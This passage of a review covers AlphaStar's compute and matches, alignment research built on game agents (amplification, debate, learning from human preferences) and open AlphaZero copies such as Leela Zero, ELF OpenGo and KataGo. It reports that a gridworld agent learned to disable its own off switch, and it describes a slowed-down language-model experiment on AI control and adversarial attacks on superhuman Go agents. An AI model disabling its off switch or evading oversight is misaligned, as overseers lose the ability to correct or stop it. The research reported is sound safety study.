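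A widely cited estimate of the computation comes from alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. It takes the peak speed of a TPU board as 420 × 10^12 operations per second and assumes that the boards did useful work at 33% of that speed:

12 agents × 32 boards × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 2.02 × 10^23 operations

The 33% utilization rate is the weakest assumption. alexlyzhov called it reasonable for this hardware but had no source at hand. At 20% the total would be about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 50% about 3.1 × 10^23. A commenter argued for 6 × 10^22 because the 32 TPUs were single chips, whereas 420 × 10^12 FLOP per second is the speed of a whole board. But Vinyals and colleagues list 16 eight-core devices and a 128-core learner for each agent. That makes 256 cores, or 32 boards of eight cores, which supports the higher estimate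 over the commenter's.

The estimate is about three times OpenAI Five's total, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counted only the computation that adjusted the weights, while the AlphaStar estimate also includes the half of its TPU cores that chose actions in training games. The league also ran StarCraft II on ordinary processors, equivalent to about 150 processors with 28 cores each for every agent, or 50,400 cores in total. At one cent per core-hour, the price assumed earlier for OpenAI's processors, these would cost about $530,000.

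### The matches and the dispute over speed

AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018, but under narrow conditions. The games used one map and only the Protoss race, which TLO does not normally play professionally. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used recordings of the games to check what those actions were. MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the second game, when he was switching between groups of workers and a building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where each action mattered.

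In recordings of other professional games, players usually made 200 to 350 actions per minute during five-second bursts in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the matches, but warned that separating useful actions from wasted ones takes a lot of judgement. DeepMind later added a note to its announcement acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

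The later version of AlphaStar had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who had become a co-author of the paper, considered these conditions fair. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races on the European server under these limits, and Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. Surprisingly, raising the action limit made agents slightly weaker in a smaller experiment. The team suggested that faster agents may have spent their training refining how they controlled units instead of learning varied strategies.

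The dispute matters for alignment because an agent with superhuman control of its units might win without much planning. Korzekwa thought that either AI could plan over long periods and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft II required less of this than people had assumed. Slowing the agent down makes the first explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show what the network computes.

### How people beat it

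MaNa won the live game in January 2019 with harassment that exposed AlphaStar's poor control of its army. This version used a camera and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa thought those handicaps were the main reasons for the loss, but could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same weakness and MaNa had needed a few games to find it.

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on the public server, but some players later recognised it by its odd habits and posted recordings. In games they attributed to AlphaStar, it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept following failing strategies. The StarCraft researcher Dave Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

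Playing anonymously made AlphaStar's ranking fairer but made the matches a weaker test of robustness. In OpenAI's Arena, by contrast, players knew they were facing OpenAI Five and could practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their matches "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". AlphaStar could have earned its Grandmaster rating despite having a weakness that a determined opponent could exploit in nearly every game.

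### Is league training relevant to safety?

DeepMind claimed in January 2019 that league training "finds the approaches that are most reliable and least likely to go wrong". The company hoped similar methods would make AI safer in areas such as energy, where rare failures can be serious.

Some evidence supports the narrower claim that the league made AlphaStar more robust. Main exploiters became less successful against the main agents as training went on, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies. But those test agents came from similar training and the same human data, so they may have shared AlphaStar's blind spots. A stronger test would be to attack the finished agent, as DeepMind's researchers later did with their AlphaZero replicas. Later attacks on the Go program KataGo showed that self-play can leave serious weaknesses even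 in a superhuman agent.

One objection to the wider claim about safety is that "go wrong" here just means losing the game. The winning condition is fixed in the league, so league training offers little help with specifying goals. If DeepMind had mistakenly rewarded agents for gathering resources, exploiters would have helped produce agents that gathered resources reliably against any opponent, and nothing in the process would have revealed that the objective was wrong. The objection seems correct, but league training is still useful for finding failures in a system whose objective is already right.

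The January league could have supported a different alignment experiment. Irpan (2019) explains in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that each agent had a slightly different reward, and some earned extra for exploiting particular opponents. DeepMind adds that an agent might have to beat its opponents while building more of a certain unit. With the agents' weights, researchers could have tested whether an interpretability method could identify each agent's training reward. They could have checked the results against the known rewards, which is rarely possible for systems whose goals are in doubt.

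### What outsiders received

Blizzard and DeepMind announced their research tools in November 2016 (Morris, 2016, *Google and Blizzard Will Help Researchers Use Starcraft to Train Artificial Intelligence*). In August 2017 they released the StarCraft II learning environment, which lets a program observe the game and issue commands, along with a large collection of anonymous human games. Anyone could then train an agent on the same game as DeepMind, but few could afford to do it on the same scale. In *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?*, Weber (2019) advised academics to work on smaller problems and noted that it was unclear how they could even test their own programs against AlphaStar.

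With the October 2019 paper, DeepMind published recordings of all of AlphaStar's online games, details of the network and training settings, and pseudocode, which outlines the program but cannot run directly on a computer. DeepMind did not include the network's weights. AlphaStar needed only 55 million weights to play and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a university could easily have run it.

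*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded games, and DeepMind released working code with it. About 20 million such games were public, and the benchmark uses 1.4 million of them. Learning from recordings takes much less computation because the computer does not have to run the game during training. The code covers the network design, data processing and imitation learning. Outsiders still could not rerun the league because, according to DeepMind, the release includes no code for reinforcement learning through live play.

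The resulting agents were also much weaker than AlphaStar. On a scale where one of the game's built-in opponents scores 1,000, the best of them scored 1,578 and the final AlphaStar scored 2,968. The benchmark's main agents have no memory, because imitation worked better without an LSTM in these experiments. This makes them poorly suited to the kind of study OpenAI ran on OpenAI Five's hidden state.

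Mathieu and colleagues found a failure relevant to alignment research. Adding a tree search during play improved an agent, but when they trained an agent to imitate the search's choices, it soon settled on a few actions whose value it overestimated. The team thinks the search chose actions unlike those in the human games, and that the value estimates for such actions were unreliable. The agent was getting better at pursuing a faulty estimate of success, although the reward itself was correct.

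Other groups produced stronger open agents. The Chinese AI company SenseTime (2022) released DI-star and said the agent had matched top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games. SourcePulse's *DI-star* gives instructions for downloading the trained model and playing against it on an old version of StarCraft II. Researchers could query a strong agent, inspect its weights and train an exploiter against it without paying for the original training. *mini AlphaStar*, a smaller reproduction, also came with a trained model.

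Training also came to need less computation. *SCC* reports that its agent, StarCraft Commander, beat Grandmasters and top professionals after training with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. The paper describes the amount AlphaStar needed as a major obstacle for other researchers.

### An alignment experiment with a slowed-down player

In *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, Leong (2024) used StarCraft II to test how much of an advantage speed could give a weaker player. This matters for controlling advanced AI because, if developers could run a very capable system slowly without making its reasoning worse, weaker but faster overseers might be able to keep up with it.

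AlphaStar-like agents were unsuitable because they choose each action in a single pass through the network, which leaves no extended reasoning to slow down. Leong instead used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, with software that described the game in text and turned the model's replies into commands. The model took about 6.2 seconds to reply, and Leong added delays while the game continued. Its opponent was the weakest program built into StarCraft II. The model won fewer games as the delay grew:

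| Slowdown | Added delay per reply | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 6.2 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 12.3 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 18.5 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 24.6 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 30.8 seconds | 0 of 10 |

Ten games per setting are too few to distinguish 9 wins from 7, but the overall decline is clear. Leong reports that the slowed model still gave sensible orders, but that they arrived too late to stop attacks. Some decline was inevitable, since a player that never acts must lose. The experiment had no overseer, so it tested whether slowness weakens a player, not whether a weaker system could supervise that player.

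A commenter raised a more serious problem. The model had never learned to play at these speeds, whereas a player that knew it was slow could build automatic defences and concentrate on its economy. The results could therefore make slowed-down AI look safer than it is. The commenter recommended training agents from scratch at many speeds in a much simpler game, such as Pong or a large version of tic-tac-toe. Leong replied that future models might work out that they were too slow and change their strategy. Leong added that StarCraft II was complex enough to reveal such behaviour and popular enough for people to judge it.

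## What safety researchers did with these systems from 2016 to 2019

From 2016 to 2019, alignment researchers mostly argued about the game agents and borrowed ideas from them. They cited AlphaGo's results in a dispute about how fast AI might advance, and its training method inspired two proposals for aligning stronger systems, amplification and debate. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran their experiments on Atari games and tiny grid worlds, although their employers had trained the world's strongest game agents.

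### Lessons from AlphaGo's games

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written during the match against Lee Sedol, he tried to explain why professional commentators had thought the early games were close. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it may have been pulling ahead all along without building the visible lead people expect from a strong player. Yudkowsky saw this as a small example of a general problem. A system that pursues its stated objective very effectively may drop features people assumed would come with success, and its opponents may not notice they are losing until the end. He did not think AlphaGo was hiding its strength, since it probably had no model of humans.

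AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated the analysis. The program now looked "superhuman with bugs". Yudkowsky said MIRI had not thought this possibility through in much detail because it depended on how a system was built and arose only if AI did little or nothing to improve itself. Game agents could help researchers study it, as the attack on the AlphaZero replicas later showed. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a LessWrong thread, one commenter asked whether the success of neural networks meant that MIRI should rethink its approach.

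Only DeepMind could have tested Yudkowsky's first idea, because the test required comparing AlphaGo's private estimates of its chance of winning with the professionals' commentary, move by move.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their arguments. Yudkowsky believed that a better basic design could bring sudden, large gains. Hanson expected progress to depend on many specialised parts and much accumulated knowledge, spread across many companies.

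In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's side of the debate. The program played better without the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries. One laboratory with a simple design had pulled far ahead of everyone else. Computer Go had also gone from well below professional level to well above it in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

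Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. The question for Hanson was whether a single system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and Hanson thought this would take complicated combinations of many tools. One reader objected that Hanson was treating a surprising result as almost no evidence.

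The reader had a point, because Hanson's view made AlphaGo Zero's simplicity somewhat surprising. But Go can be simulated perfectly and each game has an undisputed winner, so a program can generate as much training data as its owner can pay for. AlphaGo Zero showed how quickly a simple method can advance under those conditions, but it was much weaker evidence about tasks without them. Yudkowsky later wrote that general systems had needed even less complexity than the original argument against Hanson had suggested, but the evidence for that came from other AI systems.

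Neither side needed access to AlphaGo Zero, because the dispute was about what its published results implied. Retraining the program with less computation or an older network design could have addressed part of the dispute by showing how much of the gain came from computation and how much from the network design.

### Amplification

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, saw AlphaGo Zero as a model for training an aligned system. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) starts from the difficulty of finding a reward that captures what people want. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate the choices of a tree search that uses the network, so each improves the other. Christiano proposed keeping this loop but replacing the tree search with a process that makes a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

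Suppose a system can answer only simple questions, and someone asks which of two towns gets more rain. The amplified version calls the system once to find the rainfall in each town and once more to compare the two numbers. Distillation then trains the system to give the final answer in a single step. The next round can start with harder questions because each call now goes to a more capable system. If the original system is trying to be helpful, and neither breaking up questions nor distillation changes that, the final system should be helpful and much more capable.

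The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is weakest on how the system detects its errors. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. The result therefore gives the program feedback independent of its own judgement. A system that breaks questions into smaller questions may have nothing similar to check its answers against. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable.

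Yudkowsky made a related objection with an imaginary Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a copy to reach the same internal state faster, runs the copy for longer, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving, the copies have no outside signal to get them past that point. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but expected that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough answers. The main disagreement is over whether that is true of hard questions and whether many short pieces of work can add up to the same understanding, and AlphaGo Zero could not settle either point.

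Go can still illustrate the difference between a system's aims and its abilities. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) imagines a program with excellent tree search but a value network that gives high scores to arbitrary positions. The program would be capable but misaligned, because it would be very good at reaching those positions and bad at winning. AlphaGo Zero can have the same fault on a small scale when its network overrates a bad position. Deeper search tends to correct the error, but distillation introduces new ones because the network copies the search imperfectly. AlexMennen concludes that an amplification scheme could tolerate some damage from distillation if the next round of amplification repaired it.

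Such repairs later proved limited in the AlphaZero replicas, where search could not correct an error that the network made throughout part of the tree.

Christiano thought that researchers could build a candidate amplification method into AlphaGo Zero's design and "already get empirical feedback on what works". This would have made the program a full testbed, although researchers would have had to retrain it. OpenAI ran early amplification experiments, in which the trained system performed about as well as one trained on correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. OpenAI described its work on amplification, debate and human feedback as preliminary.

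### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different use of self-play. Two copies of a system receive a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

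A debate can help a weak judge because it follows only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. She must also give a count for the numbers below 500,000, which implies a count for the rest. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

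In theory, a judge who can check a complete solution in a reasonable time can handle the class of problems known as NP. With optimal debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

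Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero as a debater with the rules of Go as the judge. A beginner cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but another copy can answer it, and the two copies can keep playing until the game ends and the beginner can count the score.

The rules of Go always settle who won a finished game, but people judging a debate make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a true argument because it conflicted with what they already believed. If so, self-play would train both copies to say what the judge wanted to hear. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems come in the form of a game with one winner and one loser.

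#### An experiment without a game agent

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, because they considered AI systems of the time too poor at conversation to debate in ordinary language. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not change them.

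| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater's win rate is impressive because it scored a win only if it beat the liar on all nine wrong digits. But the liar had to name each digit in advance. When the liar could wait and exploit any mistake the judge made, the honest debater won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

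The debaters picked pixels using a tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's, with 10,000 simulations per move but without a trained network to guide them. The experiment therefore used the game agents' algorithm but did not need the agents themselves. It tested whether honesty had an advantage with a fixed, mechanical judge, so it did not address the worry about human judges.

Researchers could have used AlphaZero for that by asking beginners to choose between two moves after watching two copies of the program argue for them over ten further turns. They could then have checked the choice with a deeper search. They would have needed only query access to the program, and stopping before the end of the game would have forced the beginners to use their own judgement.

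Later work developed the proposal without game agents. The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes conditions under which the honest side does better even when its computing time is limited. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applied self-play to language models, which were by then good enough to argue in words.

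### Learning a goal from people in Atari games

The best-known safety experiment of the period was a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robots and Atari video games without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in which the agent was doing better. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the rewards the model assigned.

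The reward model gives each moment of play a number. If the numbers in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If they choose the second clip more often than predicted, training raises its total relative to the first clip's.

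In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for choosing Atari. Each game has a true score, which they could hide from the agent and then use to measure whether it had learned the right goal. They could also replace the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score, which let them run many experiments without human labour.

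Because the researchers knew the true score, they could easily recognise failures. In one version of the 2017 experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model then sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the agent became good at not losing points but did not learn to win them. This led to extremely long rallies.

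The experiments were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25, plus $36 for roughly five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage. An outside estimate put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run at nearly $3 million, enough to pay for the computing in almost 120,000 Atari runs. Low costs let the researchers repeat their experiments and change one thing at a time. The main comparison by Ibarz and colleagues covered nine games, three training methods and four amounts of feedback, with three runs of each combination, or 324 runs. OpenAI's Dota 2 team could not afford to compare even four variants at full scale.

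### AI Safety Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built even smaller environments. Each is a grid no larger than 10 by 10 squares, in which an agent can only move up, down, left or right. The agent trains on a visible reward, and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers want. In some environments the two differ, which imitates a badly specified goal.

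For example, in two of the environments, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a target square and loses one point per step. In the first, taking the shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for this. In the second, the agent must cross a square that has a 50% chance of switching it off, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables the switch. If the agent is switched off, it stays where it is and loses a point per step until step 100. The hidden score ignores runs in which this happens.

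| Environment | Route | Average visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Shortest, pushes the box into a corner | 45 | 35 |
| Box | Longer, leaves the box movable | 43 | 43 |
| Off switch | Direct, accepts interruption | −29 | 42 |
| Off switch | Detour to disable the switch | 38 | 38 |

The visible reward is higher for the worse choice in both cases. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning agents, and both pushed the box into the corner. One also learned to disable the off switch. The other was indifferent to the switch, as theory had predicted from the way that agent learns.

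The paper gives two reasons for using such simple environments. They make learning easy and leave few other factors that could explain a result, and an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in a complicated setting. The team trained each agent 20 times per environment and, because one agent was unstable, discarded the worst quarter of the runs. This made the averages steadier but could have hidden rare failures, which matter a great deal in a safety test.

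"AI Safety Gridworlds" acknowledges that gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity, and that passing its tests would not prove an agent safe. Its off-switch environment has the same limitation as an off switch added to AlphaZero's board, because the agent learns only through practice to press the button that disables the switch.

Even so, researchers still use the environments. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them to test whether agents can discover safety rules that nobody has told them. It also adds text versions of the same problems, such as a database migration, which are more realistic than the grids.

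### No access, no money or no question

Safety researchers rarely experimented on these game agents. This could be because they had no access, no money, or no question that justified the cost. In his suggestion about AlphaGo Zero, Christiano implies that the agents could have been useful testbeds for alignment, but he does not mention access as an obstacle.

Lack of access is a good explanation for outsiders. MIRI could not inspect AlphaGo, and Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because of Google's specialised chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Lack of access is a weaker explanation for the companies' own safety researchers. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, co-wrote the Atari and gridworld papers, and OpenAI's Dota 2 team studied its agent's hidden state in 2019. Safety researchers at these companies were not guaranteed time on another team's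 system, but they could probably get permission more easily than outsiders could.

Cost mattered most for experiments that needed retraining. The research on human preferences changed the source of the reward, so every comparison required training new agents, which would have been extremely expensive with AlphaGo Zero. But cost does not explain the lack of experiments on finished agents, because they were cheap to run. The attack on the AlphaZero replicas showed that they could also be cheap to attack.

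The safety teams' papers point towards the third explanation. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, note that Dota 2 and StarCraft II have a clear winner, whereas most useful tasks have no ready-made reward. They were studying how to convey a goal that exists only in a user's intentions. They wanted AI to find brilliant solutions like move 37, AlphaGo's celebrated surprise in its second game against Lee, without exploiting bugs or loopholes. For studying how an AI learns goals, an Atari game with the score hidden from the agent was nearly as useful as Go and needed a tiny fraction of the computation.

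That reasoning does not cover robustness or planning inside a network. Gridworld agents were too simple to show how a superhuman player fails, and "AI Safety Gridworlds" left out interpretability because it was hard to express in such an environment. A large trained agent would have been much more useful for studying both subjects. Robustness was already an obvious subject after AlphaGo's loss in game four. The question of learned search became clear later, and Hubinger and colleagues defined mesa-optimizers only in 2019, three years after AlphaGo.

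Researchers were also still deciding how much experiments could contribute. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective, describes a partial shift towards practical, empirical work that began around when OpenAI was founded. Some researchers doubted that tests on weak systems would be informative, because an AI's behaviour might change abruptly once it understood its own training. Since a Go program would never understand its training, anyone who accepted that argument had little reason to spend millions of dollars on one.

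The lack of a suitable question therefore seems to best explain why safety teams inside the companies did not use these systems more. Cost was probably almost as important for experiments that required retraining. The evidence is indirect, since researchers seldom record the experiments they decide against. For outsiders who wanted to study robustness or learned search, the main barrier was access, which began to improve when volunteers trained open copies of AlphaZero.

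## Open copies of AlphaZero and the falling cost of training one

DeepMind kept the weights of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero private, but its papers explained the method well enough for others to train their own versions. Volunteers, engineers at Google and Facebook, and a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street did so between 2017 and 2019. From May 2018, anyone could download a superhuman Go agent, including its weights. Training one from scratch still took a large company's hardware or a crowd of volunteers until 2019, when the cost fell sharply.

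### Programs trained by volunteers

The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017, soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. Leela Zero's project page describes it as an open-source AlphaGo Zero, but the code comes without weights. By the page's estimate, recomputing them on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years.

Volunteers could divide up the work because self-play games do not depend on one another. Each volunteer's computer downloads the current network, plays games with it and sends them to a central server, which trains the next network on everyone's games. AlphaZero's training had used nearly all its chips to play games, so volunteers could take on most of the computation.

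The Leela Zero project published its networks as training went on. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, tested about one in five of them, from the 30th to the 225th, so outsiders had much of the training history as well as the latest weights. Wu notes, however, that bugs slowed the first 10–15% of the run and that some of the training data is no longer online. The evidence that Leela Zero became superhuman comes from its results against other programs. Its last networks were much stronger than Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which had beaten top professionals.

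Leela Chess Zero applied the same approach to chess from early 2018. Albert Silver reported in *Leela Chess Zero* (26 April 2018) that after about two months the free program was playing at a rating of 2700 on good hardware. That is roughly the level of a strong grandmaster, and below the best human players. In May 2019 it won the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish in the final. Stockfish was also free and superhuman, but people had written its evaluation function by hand, so researchers could not use it to study what a network learns from self-play.

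According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the tree search program reads the network from a separate file. Researchers can therefore study the network without the search. Since 2022 the networks have been transformers, like language models, so researchers can often adapt tools made for one to the other.

### Facebook's release in May 2018

Facebook's researchers began their own reproduction of AlphaZero in early 2018. In the slides for *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian sums up the AlphaGo series as "Impressive Results, No code, No model" and lists questions the papers left open, including whether the trained program had any weaknesses.

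*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2 May 2018) announced the release of the code and a trained network. The program had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. It ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) and took 50 seconds per move, while the humans had unlimited time. If the two sides had been equally strong, the chance of 14 straight wins would have been 1 in 16,384. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) later reported that the full series ended 20–0.

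According to PyTorch's *Releases* page, which hosts the game files, the first two games used a weaker early version, and two of the 14 remain private at the players' request. Facebook first announced a 200–0 result against Leela Zero, then found that its set-up had given Leela Zero too little time. The corrected result was 198–2, and a longer test ended 980–18.

May 2018 is therefore the earliest month with good evidence that an outsider could download a superhuman Go agent trained by AlphaZero's kind of self-play. This was 26 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and five months after the AlphaZero preprint. Other releases followed. Plaat lists PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent, which also came with a trained network.

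The Go community soon combined the open programs. Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that someone had converted Facebook's weights to Leela Zero's format, although the first attempt had problems. Leela Zero later trained partly on games played by ELF OpenGo's networks. This probably helped it learn faster, but it also means the two programs are not independent. If both have the same flaw, Leela Zero may have picked it up from those games, so the shared flaw is weaker evidence of a general problem with self-play.

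#### A training history for outsiders

Tian and colleagues changed the code while training Facebook's first model, so nobody could reproduce the run. They then trained a new model from scratch on 2,000 GPUs, and it became superhuman after 9 days of a 16-day run. In February 2019, Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* announced the release of this model, along with all 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate versions of the model.

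The run had 1.5 million training steps, so one version was saved every 1,000 steps on average. DeepMind's researchers later saved their new copies of AlphaZero just as often to find out when human chess concepts appeared. An outsider could have begun a similar study of Go in early 2019 without training a network.

Tian and colleagues used the history to study ladders, chases in which one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to escape, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. Whether the chase works may depend on a stone far away, so the player has to look many moves ahead along a single line. The network learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. According to Tian, it is still strong because it avoids such positions by playing other moves.

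ELF OpenGo thus had a known weakness that its 20–0 record did not show. In some of the professional games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly when a weakness of this kind came up, but the humans could not keep their advantage.

#### Minigo

Google engineers with no connection to DeepMind's project built Minigo. Jackson and Hoak say in *Minigo* (2019) that they built it because they loved Go and wondered whether outsiders could replicate AlphaGo Zero's results. *Minigo* reports that the program could play evenly with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after ten days of training on 800 Google TPU devices. The run would have cost about $1.2 million at the 2018 rental price, although Google provided some of the project's resources.

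Minigo's project page offers trained models for download, along with the training data for most versions up to the 13th. The developers aimed for readable code over maximum strength, which helps researchers who want to change the training method.

### How KataGo cut the cost

David Wu of Jane Street developed KataGo to make self-play training more efficient. Jane Street's early announcement, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, described the program as "strong professional or possibly superhuman". A longer run then used about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or about 513 GPU-days. Facebook used roughly 27,000 GPU-days, also on V100s, to train ELF OpenGo's final model, which is about 50 times as many.

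KataGo won 60% to 64% of its games against ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) states that KataGo had also beaten Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days. Wu's paper claims only that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero. It does not establish that the 513-GPU-day run overtook Leela Zero's strongest networks.

#### More to learn from each game

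AlphaZero's network learns to predict who will win from only the final result of each game. If Black loses because a group of stones in one corner dies, the result doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, so it needs many games to learn this.

KataGo's network also predicts who will own each of the board's 361 points at the end. For every point, training applies a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the eventual owner. Suppose it gave 90% to one player at every point and was wrong about 20 points in the corner:

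20 wrong points: 20 × (−log 0.1) ≈ 46

341 right points: 341 × (−log 0.9) ≈ 36

The corner covers less than 6% of the board but accounts for more than half of the penalty, so training mainly corrects the network's estimates there. KataGo also predicts the final score and the opponent's next move. These extra outputs, called auxiliary targets, help the network learn but are not used to choose its moves.

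#### Varied search effort

The network's two main outputs need different kinds of data. Its estimate of the game's result improves with more finished games, even if the play is slightly worse. Its move probabilities improve only if the search is deep enough to find better moves than the network would pick without it. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move, which helps the move probabilities but leaves less compute for finishing games.

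At the start of its main run, KataGo gave a quarter of the moves a full search of 600 visits and the rest a quick search of 100. The average was

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 visits per move

so KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as it could with a full search every time. It trained only on positions from the full searches, which kept the quick searches from lowering the quality of the move data.

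KataGo also guarantees a minimum number of visits to each move that the search has tried at the root, because in AlphaZero a good move can look bad on its first visit and never be visited again. If the move still looks bad after the extra visits, the program removes them from the training data so that the network does not learn to favor it.

#### A view of the whole board

Most layers in AlphaZero's network combine information only from neighbouring points. If each layer covers a 3-by-3 area, information moves one point per layer and needs 18 layers to cross a 19-by-19 board. This is a handicap in a ko, a fight over a single stone, because distant positions affect the fight. The rules forbid retaking the stone immediately, so players first make threats elsewhere on the board.

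KataGo adds global pooling, which computes the average and maximum of a feature over the whole board and makes them available at every point. For example, one layer might detect possible ko threats, and pooling could then pass information about whether any exist to the part of the network that evaluates the ko.

Wu measured the effect of each change by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. The table gives the resulting increase in the time needed to reach the same strength:

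| Change left out | Training time |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 times as long |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varied search effort | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Minimum visits and cleaned-up move data | 1.25 times |

The factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves much of the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu suspects that the changes help more in longer runs and that some of the difference comes from how the teams built their systems. Testing this directly would have required thousands of GPUs or TPUs, which Wu did not have.

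KataGo's Go-specific inputs include which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder and how many empty points surround each group. Interpretability researchers who found a ladder concept inside KataGo would therefore learn little about what self-play teaches. Leela Zero is a better subject for that question because its network receives no such inputs.

### KataGo from 2019 to 2026

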